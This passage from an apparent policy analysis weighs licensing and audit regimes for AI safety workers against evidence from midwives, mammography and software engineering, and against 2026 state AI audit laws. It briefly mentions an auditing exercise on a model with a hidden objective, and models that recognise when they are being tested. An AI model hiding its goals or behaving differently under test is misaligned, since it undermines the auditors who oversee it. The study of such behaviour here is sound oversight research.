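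"A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States" estimates that moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raises wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but cuts employment by 29%. An occupation with 1,000 workers would shrink to about 710, and total hours worked would fall by about 27%. Consumers seem to value licensed workers more, which offsets about 80% of the increase in prices. Workers do worse, since higher wages make up for only about 60% of the cost of the extra training. Overall, licensing reduces the value that workers and consumers get from the occupation by about 12%.

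Licensing rules often exempt people already in the job from the cost of training, which helps explain why they tend to support licensing. The health physicists who received certificates without an examination in 1960 had a similar advantage, although their certificate was voluntary.

The 12% loss applies to occupations that some states license and others don't. When Kleiner and Soltas extrapolated to occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, they estimated that a licence raises what consumers will pay by 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile. They also left out harm to third parties, which is the main reason to consider a licence for AI. The fall in employment is still a concern, because AI safety work has few experienced people and a licence that kept out a quarter of them could leave some systems untested.

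### Licences and customer ratings

Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, examined whether licensing improves quality, using records of more than a million requests on an American website where people hire plumbers, painters and other home-service workers. Workers could upload proof of a licence, and the site showed customers a badge once it had checked the document, typically about six days later. Because the length of this delay was more or less random, the researchers could compare the same worker's chances of being hired just before and just after the badge appeared. The badge made no detectable difference to those chances, but a worker's first review did.

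In a separate national survey of people who had recently paid for home improvements, fewer than 1% named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone. Only 61% were sure that the person they hired had a licence. Some of the others may have assumed that everyone who does such work has one.

The researchers also scored how strict each state's rules were for each occupation. Rhode Island's rules for plumbers, which require five years' experience and two examinations, scored about one standard deviation above the average, while Massachusetts's rules for painting contractors, which require only a $250 fee, scored about one standard deviation below it.

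| Effect of rules one standard deviation stricter | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Number of quotes a customer receives | 2.2% lower |
| Price the customer agrees to | 3.2% higher |
| Chance of a five-star review | No detectable change |
| Chance that the customer uses the site again | No detectable improvement |

The price effect was much larger for expensive jobs. In the published version, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) report some evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes. If so, a licence matters least where customers can easily see how good the work is and tell others.

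Ratings are a poor measure of safety, however, because a customer can see a crooked tile but not a dangerous wire behind it. Suppose one job in 1,000 has a serious hidden fault and stricter rules halve that rate. Even if every affected customer noticed the fault and withheld a fifth star, the stricter rules would raise the share of five-star reviews by only 0.05 percentage points, far too little for this study to detect. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed rare mistakes, delayed harm and harm to other people. These failures matter most in AI safety work, so the study is better evidence about the cost of strict rules than about their benefit.

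### Midwives and maternal deaths

The strongest evidence that a licence can save lives comes from births in the early twentieth-century United States, when most women gave birth at home and one doctor or midwife was responsible for the outcome. About 650 mothers died for every 100,000 live births, many of them from infections. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began requiring midwives to have a licence. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared the change in deaths after these laws with the change over the same years in states that hadn't yet passed one.

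A study of midwife licensing found that it reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%, or roughly 47 fewer deaths per 100,000 births at the average rate. That estimate covers all mothers, including those who used a doctor. If midwives attended 40% of births, as they did before the First World War, and that share didn't change, deaths among their own patients fell by about 18%.

States that licensed midwives might have been improving public health in other ways at the same time. But deaths that a midwife could not have prevented, such as those from malaria, influenza, tetanus and infections unrelated to childbirth, did not fall when the laws took effect. Maternal deaths also showed no sign of falling faster in these states before licensing began.

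The content of the laws is more useful for AI than the overall result. In eight of the 18 states with data from before and after the change, a midwife could get a licence by taking basic instruction from a public health nurse or county official. Midwives were mostly taught to keep clean, to avoid interfering with the birth and to know when to call a doctor. Even these laws reduced deaths by about 5%. States that required an examination did no better, though the estimate is imprecise. States that required a diploma from a midwifery school may have done better, but the difference could be due to chance. The effect was largest in cities, where officials seem to have enforced the laws more strictly.

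The researchers found no fall in the number of women who described themselves as midwives in the census. They could not count the untrained neighbours and relatives who also attended births, so the total supply of help may have fallen undetected.

Later studies rarely find such a benefit. Kleiner and Robert Kudrle examined Air Force recruits and found that those from states with the strictest rules for dentists didn't have healthier teeth. Kiser studied American births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20% to 30% when states began licensing midwives who weren't nurses, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. Licensing gave women more choice in this case because it gave these midwives a legal way to practise.

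One explanation is that most of the benefit comes from the first requirement. In 1900 many midwives had no training, and a few hours of instruction could teach them something that saved lives. A modern dentist already has years of training, so a harder examination adds little. AI safety workers are closer to the midwives' position, since almost none of them have to meet any standard. But an AI safety course would need to teach something as reliable as the fact that clean hands prevent infection, which the midwives' instructors already knew.

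### Mammography since 1992

The closest test in radiation work is the Mammography Quality Standards Act, which Congress passed in 1992 after finding that many clinics took breast X-rays too poor to show small tumours. Since October 1994 it has been illegal to run a mammography clinic in the United States without a certificate under the act, which the Food and Drug Administration administers. The act and its rules combine several of the parts of the radiation system:

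- **Qualified staff.** The doctors who read the images, the technologists who take them and the medical physicists who test the machines must all meet standards of training and experience. A doctor must read at least 960 mammograms every two years to stay qualified.
- **An accredited facility.** An approved body, usually the American College of Radiology, reviews the clinic's equipment, doses and sample images.
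- **Yearly checks.** A medical physicist surveys the equipment every year, and a government inspector visits.

Inspectors compare image quality between clinics using a phantom, an acrylic block containing imitation fibres, calcium specks and lumps. With the standard phantom for film, a passing image had to show at least four of the six fibres, three of the five groups of specks and three of the five lumps. AI evaluators could test one another in much the same way, using planted weaknesses.

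The share of facilities failing image-quality tests fell from about 11% before the law to about 2% afterwards, according to the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Almost no study of licensing has found a change this large.

Researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the staff qualifications, because the act imposed all its requirements on nearly the whole country at once. They had no group of states with accredited clinics but unqualified staff, or the reverse, to compare. Quality was also already improving. The American College of Radiology had run voluntary accreditation since 1987, some states had their own rules, and manufacturers were selling better film and machines. Some of the worst clinics may have closed instead of improving.

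The phantom also tests only image quality, which depends on the machine, the film and the people who look after them. A doctor can still miss a tumour in a perfect image. Better phantom scores therefore don't show that the doctors' qualifications had any effect, or that fewer women died. If AI developers had to hire certified evaluators, open their laboratories to inspectors and pass calibration tests in the same year, researchers would likewise struggle to tell which requirement had helped.

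### The examination that few software engineers took

Software engineers have already tried something close to what advocates of an AI safety licence propose. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers became the first in the country to recognise software engineering as a distinct discipline for a licence. One reason was public safety, since software increasingly controlled things like traffic signals and power grids. Another was that Texas, like most states, restricts the title "engineer" to licence holders, and thousands of programmers had "software engineer" on their business cards. John Speed, who had run the board, explains in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (1999) that it wanted to give them an easier way to comply.

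No national examination existed, so Texas asked applicants for references from nine people, five of them licensed engineers, and at least 16 years of experience, or 12 with an accredited engineering degree.

In May 1999 the council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. A year later the ACM withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society, its counterpart for engineers, because it thought the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing. According to Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, the council feared that the public would take a licence as a guarantee that software was dependable, which nobody yet knew enough to give. Candidates would also have had to study subjects such as fluid mechanics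 and thermodynamics, because the only legal route was the general licence for engineers.

An ACM task force led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, two specialists in safety-critical software, raised further objections. They set these out in Communications of the ACM's *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*:

- Engineers who work for a company on its own products are usually exempt from licensing, and such companies write nearly all safety-critical software.
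- Experts had not agreed on what someone must know to write such software.
- Examiners typically took three years to update a licensing examination, by which time much of the technology would have changed.
- To avoid legal challenges over marking, the examiners used only multiple-choice questions, which are a poor test of judgement.

Each of these applies to AI safety work today. The exemption may be the most important, because a law that licensed evaluators but exempted employees would cover outside consultants and miss most of the people who test frontier models.

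Two professors at Rice University in Texas, who had opposed licensing from the start, reported after four years that it had had practically no effect, good or bad (*A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, Communications of the ACM). No student had asked them about getting a licence.

Supporters continued to push for the licensing of software engineers. In 2006 Texas began to require every applicant to take an examination, which closed the route based on experience alone. There was still no software examination, so candidates had to take one in another branch of engineering, according to NSPE's *Software Engineering PE Exam Set to Launch in 2013* (2012). NCEES, which writes licensing examinations for the state boards, agreed to develop a software examination after ten boards sent letters of support. In an IEEE Computer Society survey, two-thirds of software engineers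 working in industry had favoured the idea.

*A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, 2012) describes the survey of practitioners that shaped the examination. Of 4,386 people with working email addresses, 323 (about 7%) completed the survey. They rated 44 of the 48 items of knowledge as important, and a panel used the results to plan 80 questions. Laplante and his co-authors expected nine more states to join Texas in 2013 in requiring a licence for some software work, and the rest of the country to follow eventually.

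According to NCEES, only 81 candidates took its software engineering licensing examination in the first five annual sittings, and 19 registered for the sitting in April 2018. The council reviews any examination with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. It held the last software engineering examination in April 2019.

Collins, a member of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, blamed the general engineering examination that candidates had to pass first, because many good software engineers lacked the background for it. The examination was a real obstacle, but easier entry might not have helped much. In Britain, software engineers could become chartered without such an examination, and a consultant writing alongside Speed's article reported that only a small minority had applied after about ten years. Employers and applicants were each waiting for the other, as they are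 with the CHP in Canada.

Other branches of engineering suggest that legal requirements create demand for licences. In 2001 about 40% of American civil engineers had a licence, compared with 10% of electrical engineers. Civil engineers often design roads and public buildings, and the law requires a licensed engineer to approve the plans before they go to a state agency. Only the engineer who approves them needs a licence. An AI law could similarly require one qualified person to approve each dangerous test, which would create demand for a credential without excluding everyone else from the work.

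### Britain's review of other sectors

In early 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, interviewed experts from fields including aerospace, nuclear safety, cybersecurity and medical devices about how certification had worked there. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) concludes that certification was consistently one of the last parts of governance to mature. Standards and ways of checking them had to develop first. CDEI doubted that voluntary AI schemes were ready to establish trust, but still recommended discussing certification early so that it could develop alongside the standards.

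Radiation protection fits this finding only if certification can begin before it matures. The Certified Health Physicist (CHP) credential came after exposure limits, as CDEI would expect, but long before a systematic syllabus or accredited laboratories for reading radiation badges. A profession can therefore issue certificates early and improve them as its standards develop, though clients may trust the early ones too much.

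CDEI also found that the law creates the need for certification in some sectors, such as aerospace and nuclear safety, while in others companies seek it to stand out from competitors. It noted that accidents are extremely rare in fields with strict safety rules. This doesn't show that certification prevents accidents, because those fields also have inspectors, engineering standards and thorough accident investigations. CDEI warned that more detailed certifications tend to go out of date sooner, and noted that some sustainability labels failed because consumers didn't recognise them.

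### Stable tasks, visible failures and legal demand

Credentials seem most likely to help when the work changes slowly, failures are visible, and the law gives employers a reason to care. The cases are too few and too different to prove this.

| Case | Were the tasks stable? | Could people see failures? | Did the law create demand? | What happened? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Midwives, 1900–1940 | Yes | Yes, mothers died | Yes, in 22 states | Maternal deaths fell by 7% to 8% |
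| Mammography | Mostly | Yes, on test images | Yes, nationwide | Images improved, for several possible reasons |
| Home services | Mostly | Only some of them | Yes, but rules vary | Stricter rules raised prices but not ratings |
| Software engineers | No | Often late, and hard to trace | Very little | The examination closed |

The home services case suggests that these conditions aren't enough. Stricter rules also have to change what people do, and an experienced plumber may learn nothing from another exam.

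AI safety work lacks stability because much of its practical knowledge goes out of date within months. Some failures are visible. A platform's users notice when a moderator wrongly removes a post, and a red-teamer's client finds out when an outsider gets past a safeguard the red-teamer approved. An evaluator's mistakes are more likely to stay hidden. Laws are beginning to create demand for auditors, but few require anyone to employ a qualified red-teamer or evaluator. Auditors therefore have the best case for an early credential, although a law can guarantee them clients without making their audits more accurate.

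Midwives are a better model for evaluators than software engineers are. A short compulsory course for people who run dangerous tests could cover how to check that a test environment is isolated, when to stop a test and whom to call. The incidents of 2026 suggest that some teams would have benefited from training in how to check isolation. A regulator could introduce the course at some companies a year before others and compare the results. It would learn little from counting serious incidents, because they are rare and there are only a handful of large developers. It could learn more by having inspectors test the isolation of each company's environments before and after the course and count how many fail.

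## Laws on who may audit an AI developer

In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws on audits of AI developers. California set rules for the firms that sell audits but did not require developers to buy one. Illinois required the largest developers to buy an audit every year and let them choose the auditor. Neither state requires individual auditors to pass an examination.

### California's register of auditors

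California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. The bills do different things, though CIO Dive describes them as a joint framework for independent audits. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

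An audit covered by AB 1405 assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows the safety framework that California requires it to publish would count. A red-teamer's search for ways around a chatbot's filters probably would not, unless the client wanted it as evidence of compliance. The bill also defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, which seems to exclude people who check their own employer's products. So most red-teamers, evaluators and trust-and-safety staff will not need to register.

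An applicant must file:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts covered audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, which cites the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid

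The agency publishes this information with a registration number and a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. Registered auditors must report important changes within 90 days. They also pay a yearly fee, which may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme.

AB 1405 requires no examination, degree or minimum experience. Two tax consultants who have never tested an AI model could set up an audit firm, leave the line for certifications blank, attach a procedure that cites an international standard, and receive a number, because the law does not require the agency to assess their qualifications or procedure first. New Mexico, by contrast, checks education and experience before registering anyone to provide radiation services.

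A competence rule would apply to the consultants only when they took on a client. A firm must ensure that the people it assigns "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" to do the audit, including any specialised expertise. It makes sense to assess the team as a whole, since hardly anyone knows the technology, the law and risk management equally well. But the firm assesses its own team, and nobody else has to check unless someone complains.

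The published procedures may be the most useful part of the register. A firm that advertises reliable ratings will have to explain how it knows they are reliable, and a rival or researcher can point out if it has never had two teams rate the same system. However, firms may redact trade secrets, and some will probably redact the most informative parts.

### Reports, complaints and accountants

The auditor must report the audit's scope, objectives and results, with the evidence for those results. The auditor must also suggest remedies for each deficiency where appropriate, and report whether the company has followed its own safety standards within the audit's scope. The report must list the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. Disclosing these gaps is useful because they can affect what an auditor finds. In a 2025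 Anthropic exercise, teams audited a model with a hidden objective, and the only team that failed to find it was the one that could not examine the model's internal workings or training data.

Under AB 1405, the auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit followed the law, and keeps the report and supporting documents for at least ten years. The auditor gives the report to the audited company. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, so outsiders will be able to read an auditor's methods but not its findings.

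Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate but does not have to. If it finds a violation, it must give the auditor written notice and a chance to correct or contest the violation before it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. AB 1405 sets no fine of its own, but removal is a heavy penalty because the firm can no longer legally sell covered audits. A firm that never registered cannot be removed, so the state would presumably have to pursue it under general laws on unfair business practices.

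Complaints may be rare, because the auditor's employees and the client are best placed to recognise a careless audit, and a client that wanted quick approval has no reason to complain. Much of the scheme's enforcement may therefore depend on the employees, whom AB 1405 protects from retaliation if they report a violation.

AB 1405 requires accountants to register, but it treats licensed accountants and their firms as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they cover the required subjects and follow their own professional standards. If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. Accountants are therefore the only registrants whom AB 1405 ties to a personal licence and an existing disciplinary system. The examinations for that licence test accounting, so an accountant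 will know how to sample records and handle a conflict of interest but may not know how to tell whether a model recognised that it was being tested. ISACA also built on an existing profession, but it added an examination in AI.

### Verifiers chosen by the state

SB 813 creates a more selective status, the independent verification organisation (IVO), for AI auditors that the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the measures and methods to use. The Government Operations Agency must publish its application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028, under the final text (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants will submit their qualifications, their proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let the agency verify this information.

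The agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess risks, has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An official will therefore have to decide whether the applicant is competent, which nobody does under AB 1405. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account failings such as false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because a verifier may hold details of weaknesses that a developer has not yet fixed.

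The July analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill, in which a seven-member commission would have set two tiers of standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and another for systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge AI in every industry. The legislature removed the commission and the tiers before passing the bill. The agency must now convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know the technology well, but they will also help decide who is qualified to audit their employers.

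Only the agency has to take part in SB 813's scheme. Under the bill's explicit terms, no company has to hire an IVO or be audited to develop or operate an AI system in California, and no auditor has to seek the designation. The software industry association BSA still objected to a state-specific designation and asked for rules that work with international standards. Its concern is reasonable, because Ohio and Connecticut have considered their own schemes and a small audit firm could end up applying to several states. The agency must align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, which may limit the duplication.

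Without a duty for developers to hire an IVO, the designation works like a voluntary certificate, although a court may give the audit some weight. A developer can avoid a strict audit by hiring a registered firm without the designation, or by hiring no auditor.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). The act requires each "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The term covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, have yearly revenue above $500 million. A developer whose models all stay below that amount of computing is exempt, however capable the models are. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026),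 the frontier AI laws of California and New York have no such requirement.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. This requirement applies to the organisation and tests its competence rather indirectly. An accounting firm could probably meet it through previous contracts with a specialist laboratory, but the two tax consultants could not. The law does not define technical expertise or provide for a register, examination or state approval of auditors.

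In practice, the developer decides whether its auditor is competent, though the attorney general could later argue that an audit by an unqualified firm did not count. The maximum penalty for the developer is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The law contains no penalty for a careless auditor.

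Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but frontier AI has no agreed equivalent, so the first few firms to do these audits will largely decide what they involve.

Illinois requires more disclosure of audit results than California does. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It may redact for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, but these should seldom justify removing a name. Clients and journalists will therefore be able to find out who signed the report if a model later causes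 harm that the auditor should have anticipated.

The auditor checks compliance, not how dangerous the model is, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. That framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Illinois requires the auditor to show competence but sets no such standard for those third parties, even when the auditor relies on their work, such as a virology test. In radiation protection, more of the burden of showing competence falls on those who take the measurements, because the main accreditation programme applies to the laboratories that read radiation badges.

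The audit requirement also creates very little work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a federal policy proposal, estimates that there are roughly five frontier developers. If each audit needed 20 people, compulsory audits would employ about 100, roughly the number who sat Part II of the health physicists' examination in 2015 alone. A certifying body would struggle to pay for an examination with so few candidates, most of whom would need to take it only once.

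### Federal proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) was the American proposal closest to a licence for AI auditors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, would license IVOs and set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice. CAISI could also suspend or revoke their licences. Large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it access to staff, records and unredacted documents.

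The draft would have combined California's approach with Illinois's by putting a test for auditors and a duty to hire one in the same law. Anthropic, a likely client of such auditors, also suggested exploring a licensing system for evaluators that month. But the draft would have licensed organisations, so an individual could have worked for one without a credential unless CAISI required it.

The June draft has not become law. By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, and none had passed, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

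- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

None of them would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits. Illinois also lets developers comply with a federal law instead of its own rules on incidents and independent audits, if the state designates that law as at least equivalent.

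Government evaluators would make a private credential less important because the government could set its own job requirements, as the states of Iowa and Washington do for the health physicists they employ as inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with so few developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. It also criticizes the plan it reviewed because CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The quality of these reviews would depend on CAISI's staffing. A new credential would not increase the small number of experts whom the government, audit firms and developers would all be trying to hire.

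### External evaluators under the European code

The European Union says more about evaluators than either American state does. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they have done so by following the voluntary 2025 code of practice. Developers who sign the code agree to have adequately qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests.

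To qualify, evaluators need significant expertise in the particular risk, and technical skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect confidential information. Tying expertise to the risk improves on Illinois's general wording, since someone who can test a model's knowledge of biological viruses may know little about hacking. But as in Illinois, the developer is the first to judge who qualifies, and the code specifies no examination or certificate.

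The code lets a developer skip the external tests in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to find one. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

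The second exception is practical, because a strict rule could stop a release just because a few experts were busy. But a developer loses little if its search for an evaluator fails, so it has little reason to help train more of them. A hospital that loses its radiation safety officer has much less leeway, because it can use a temporary replacement only briefly.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it asks for four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves,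 a phrase that also appears in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

The accord does not define who qualifies as the external assessor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained in November that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the criticism is correct. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so the auditors' future clients may write the missing definition.

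| Measure | Must developers hire an assessor? | Who decides whether the assessor is qualified? | What competence does it require? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California AB 1405 | No | The audit firm | A team with the necessary skills between them |
| California SB 813 | No | The Government Operations Agency | Staff with sufficient technical expertise, with details due by 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | Demonstrated competence, including experience of engaging safety experts |
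| June 2026 federal draft, not law | Yes, twice a year | CAISI, through a licence | Qualifications that CAISI would set |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if they signed it, with exceptions | The developer | Expertise in the particular risk and experience of testing models |
| White House accord | They promised to | The developer | None stated |

### Whether audits or auditors should come first

California's legislators tried to require audits before they tried to register auditors. Early versions of the state's 2025 laws on frontier models and companion chatbots required independent audits, but the final versions did not. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in July 2026 that no bill requiring independent audits of AI had yet become law in the state, although two more chatbot bills that would require yearly audits were still before the legislature.

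The committee saw the main obstacle as the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct audits, which standards auditors must apply and how to ensure that they are competent and independent. It drew on a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups opposed an early form of AB 1405, the bill that would begin to organise the AI auditing industry. The groups argued that this industry was "virtually non-existent" and that auditors should be certified professionals who face consequences for misconduct. Legislators could not require audits because there were too few qualified auditors, partly because firms have little reason to train staff or develop standards for a service that nobody has to buy.

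The case for building the profession first is that a bad audit can do more harm than no audit if it leads regulators and the public to relax. Early firms may also become entrenched and then resist stricter standards. But the business groups weakened their own argument in their response to SB 813, which proposed that the state set criteria for auditors. TechNet opposed the bill, and the Chamber opposed it unless amended. They preferred established standards bodies, which is defensible, but the Chamber itself described those bodies as working over many years. If the legislature waited for the profession to develop and also left the criteria to those bodies, audits would not begin for a long time.

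In radiation protection, the demand for specialists mostly came first, because licence holders had legal duties before anyone could hold a certificate. People could therefore learn on the job, and their employers had a reason to pay them. But workers also relied for years on radiation-badge laboratories, most of which failed their first serious test. An early AI audit mandate would probably have a similar drawback, and audit reports should state clearly how little the auditors could establish.

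Requiring audits does not always create a market for them, however. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study, they found only 18 that had posted an audit. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law covered their tools. The European Union's Digital Services Act gave large platforms much less room to decide whether they were covered, and they did get yearly audits, many from big accounting firms. Illinois's law is closer to the European one because it defines the developers it covers by revenue and computing power, so existing firms may take most of the auditing work there too.

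Illinois gave the market about 18 months to prepare. Its audits begin on California's deadline for publishing its criteria for IVOs, a year before California's register has to open. California could use the early reports to revise those criteria. It will be able to compare auditors' findings with what later went wrong, whereas the health physicists' board had only the careers of respected colleagues to work from.

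### From registered firms to qualified people

The new laws could lead to a credential for individuals, although none of them creates one. AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence. Officials who had to decide whether hundreds of applicants were competent would find it convenient to accept a recognised certificate, as state health departments did once health physicists had one. The same could happen when California judges whether an IVO's staff have enough expertise, or when an Illinois developer has to defend its choice of auditor.

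The register may also encourage certification before anyone requires it. It will list every firm's certifications alongside those of its competitors, so a firm with none may send its staff to take whatever examination is available. A firm could obtain the credentials now on sale and still employ nobody who can test a frontier model.

An exam for auditors is harder to justify in such a small market. There are five developers and perhaps a dozen serious audit firms, so officials can read the staff's CVs, look at past reports and telephone previous clients, which would probably tell them more than a multiple-choice test. Firms can also work together to meet a rule about collective competence. Desai describes a joint service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC that combines the accountants' established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents,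 so no individual has to know both subjects.

If these laws lead to a personal credential, its most likely holder is the lead auditor, whose signature Illinois already requires. California could require at least one qualified person to sign each covered audit, as a licensed engineer must approve the plans for a public building, without requiring a credential for the rest of the team. Only a few people in a small workforce would then need one. The credential would not cover the people inside AI companies who run the dangerous tests, because registers of outside auditors don't include them.

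## Liability for operators, auditors and safety staff

Under radiation law, dose limits and dose records largely determine who pays for harm. AI has no equivalent of either, so if a developer causes serious harm after passing an audit, courts and legislators have to decide how much weight to give that audit, the company's own policy or an expert's judgement.

### One insured system for nuclear accidents

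In the 1950s, power companies did not want to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the risk. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator of a large reactor must buy the most private insurance available, which has been $500 million per site since 2024. If claims from an accident exceed that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. With about 95 reactors, this could add about $15 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation.

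The insurance covers anyone who might be legally responsible, including suppliers, contractors and individual staff. An injured neighbour can therefore find someone able to pay without first establishing whether the operator, the pump maker or a health physicist made the mistake. Lawyers call this channelling. In the most serious accidents, operators also give up most of their defences, including the argument that they took reasonable care.

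Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators don't have to insure against the worst accidents. But the shared second layer gives each operator a financial interest in the others' safety, since any of them may have to pay for a competitor's accident.

### The dose limit as the standard of care

In ordinary lawsuits over radiation, claimants must show that the operator fell below the standard of care, the conduct a court expects of a reasonable person or professional in the same position. In 1984 the Supreme Court left juries considerable freedom by ruling that federal regulation of nuclear safety did not prevent a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law to the estate of Karen Silkwood, a worker contaminated with plutonium. After Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act in 1988, appeals courts gave federal dose limits a much larger role in these cases.

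In *O'Conner v. Commonwealth Edison* (1994), a pipefitter blamed his cataracts on radiation at the Quad Cities nuclear plant in Illinois. The Seventh Circuit appeals court held that the federal dose limits defined the operator's duty to him. He lost because he could not show that his dose had exceeded those limits.

The Third Circuit took a similar view in *In re TMI* (1995), which concerned about 2,000 claims from the Three Mile Island accident. It held that the operator's duty was to keep radiation at the edge of the site within the federal limits. The claimants wanted that duty to include ALARA, the requirement to reduce doses further where reasonable. The court refused because this would have let juries decide how much radiation a plant could release. So if the NRC now abolishes ALARA, the change may weaken injured people's claims less than the dispute over the rule suggests.

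Claimants had to prove both that a limit had been exceeded and that radiation had caused their illness. In 1999 the same court upheld the rejection of ten test cases because the claimants lacked reliable evidence of a large enough dose.

These rulings gave operators certainty and made accurate badge records valuable to both sides. They would be a dangerous model for capability thresholds, which AI developers write for themselves. If a court treated these thresholds as the standard of care, a developer could reduce its liability by promising less. A court could sensibly use a threshold as evidence of what the developer knew about a danger and still ask whether a reasonable developer would have done more.

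### Turning a dose record into compensation

Even a perfect dose record cannot show whether radiation caused a particular person's cancer, because tumours caused by radiation usually look the same as others. Since 2001 the American compensation programme for nuclear weapons workers has therefore calculated a probability of causation.

Suppose 100 people in an unexposed group develop a certain cancer, and 130 do so in an otherwise identical group that received radiation. The excess relative risk (ERR) is the extra 30 cases divided by the original 100, or 0.3. Of the 130 cancers in the exposed group, 30 are extra, so the probability that radiation caused any one of them is 30/130, or 23%. In general,

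PC = ERR / (1 + ERR)

An ERR of 1 means that radiation has doubled the risk, which gives a 50% probability that it caused the illness. The programme pays if the probability reaches 50%, but officials use a very high estimate to allow for uncertainty. The programme's software calculates a range of possible ERRs, reflecting doubts about both the worker's dose and the effects of radiation, and officials take the 99th percentile of the resulting probabilities.

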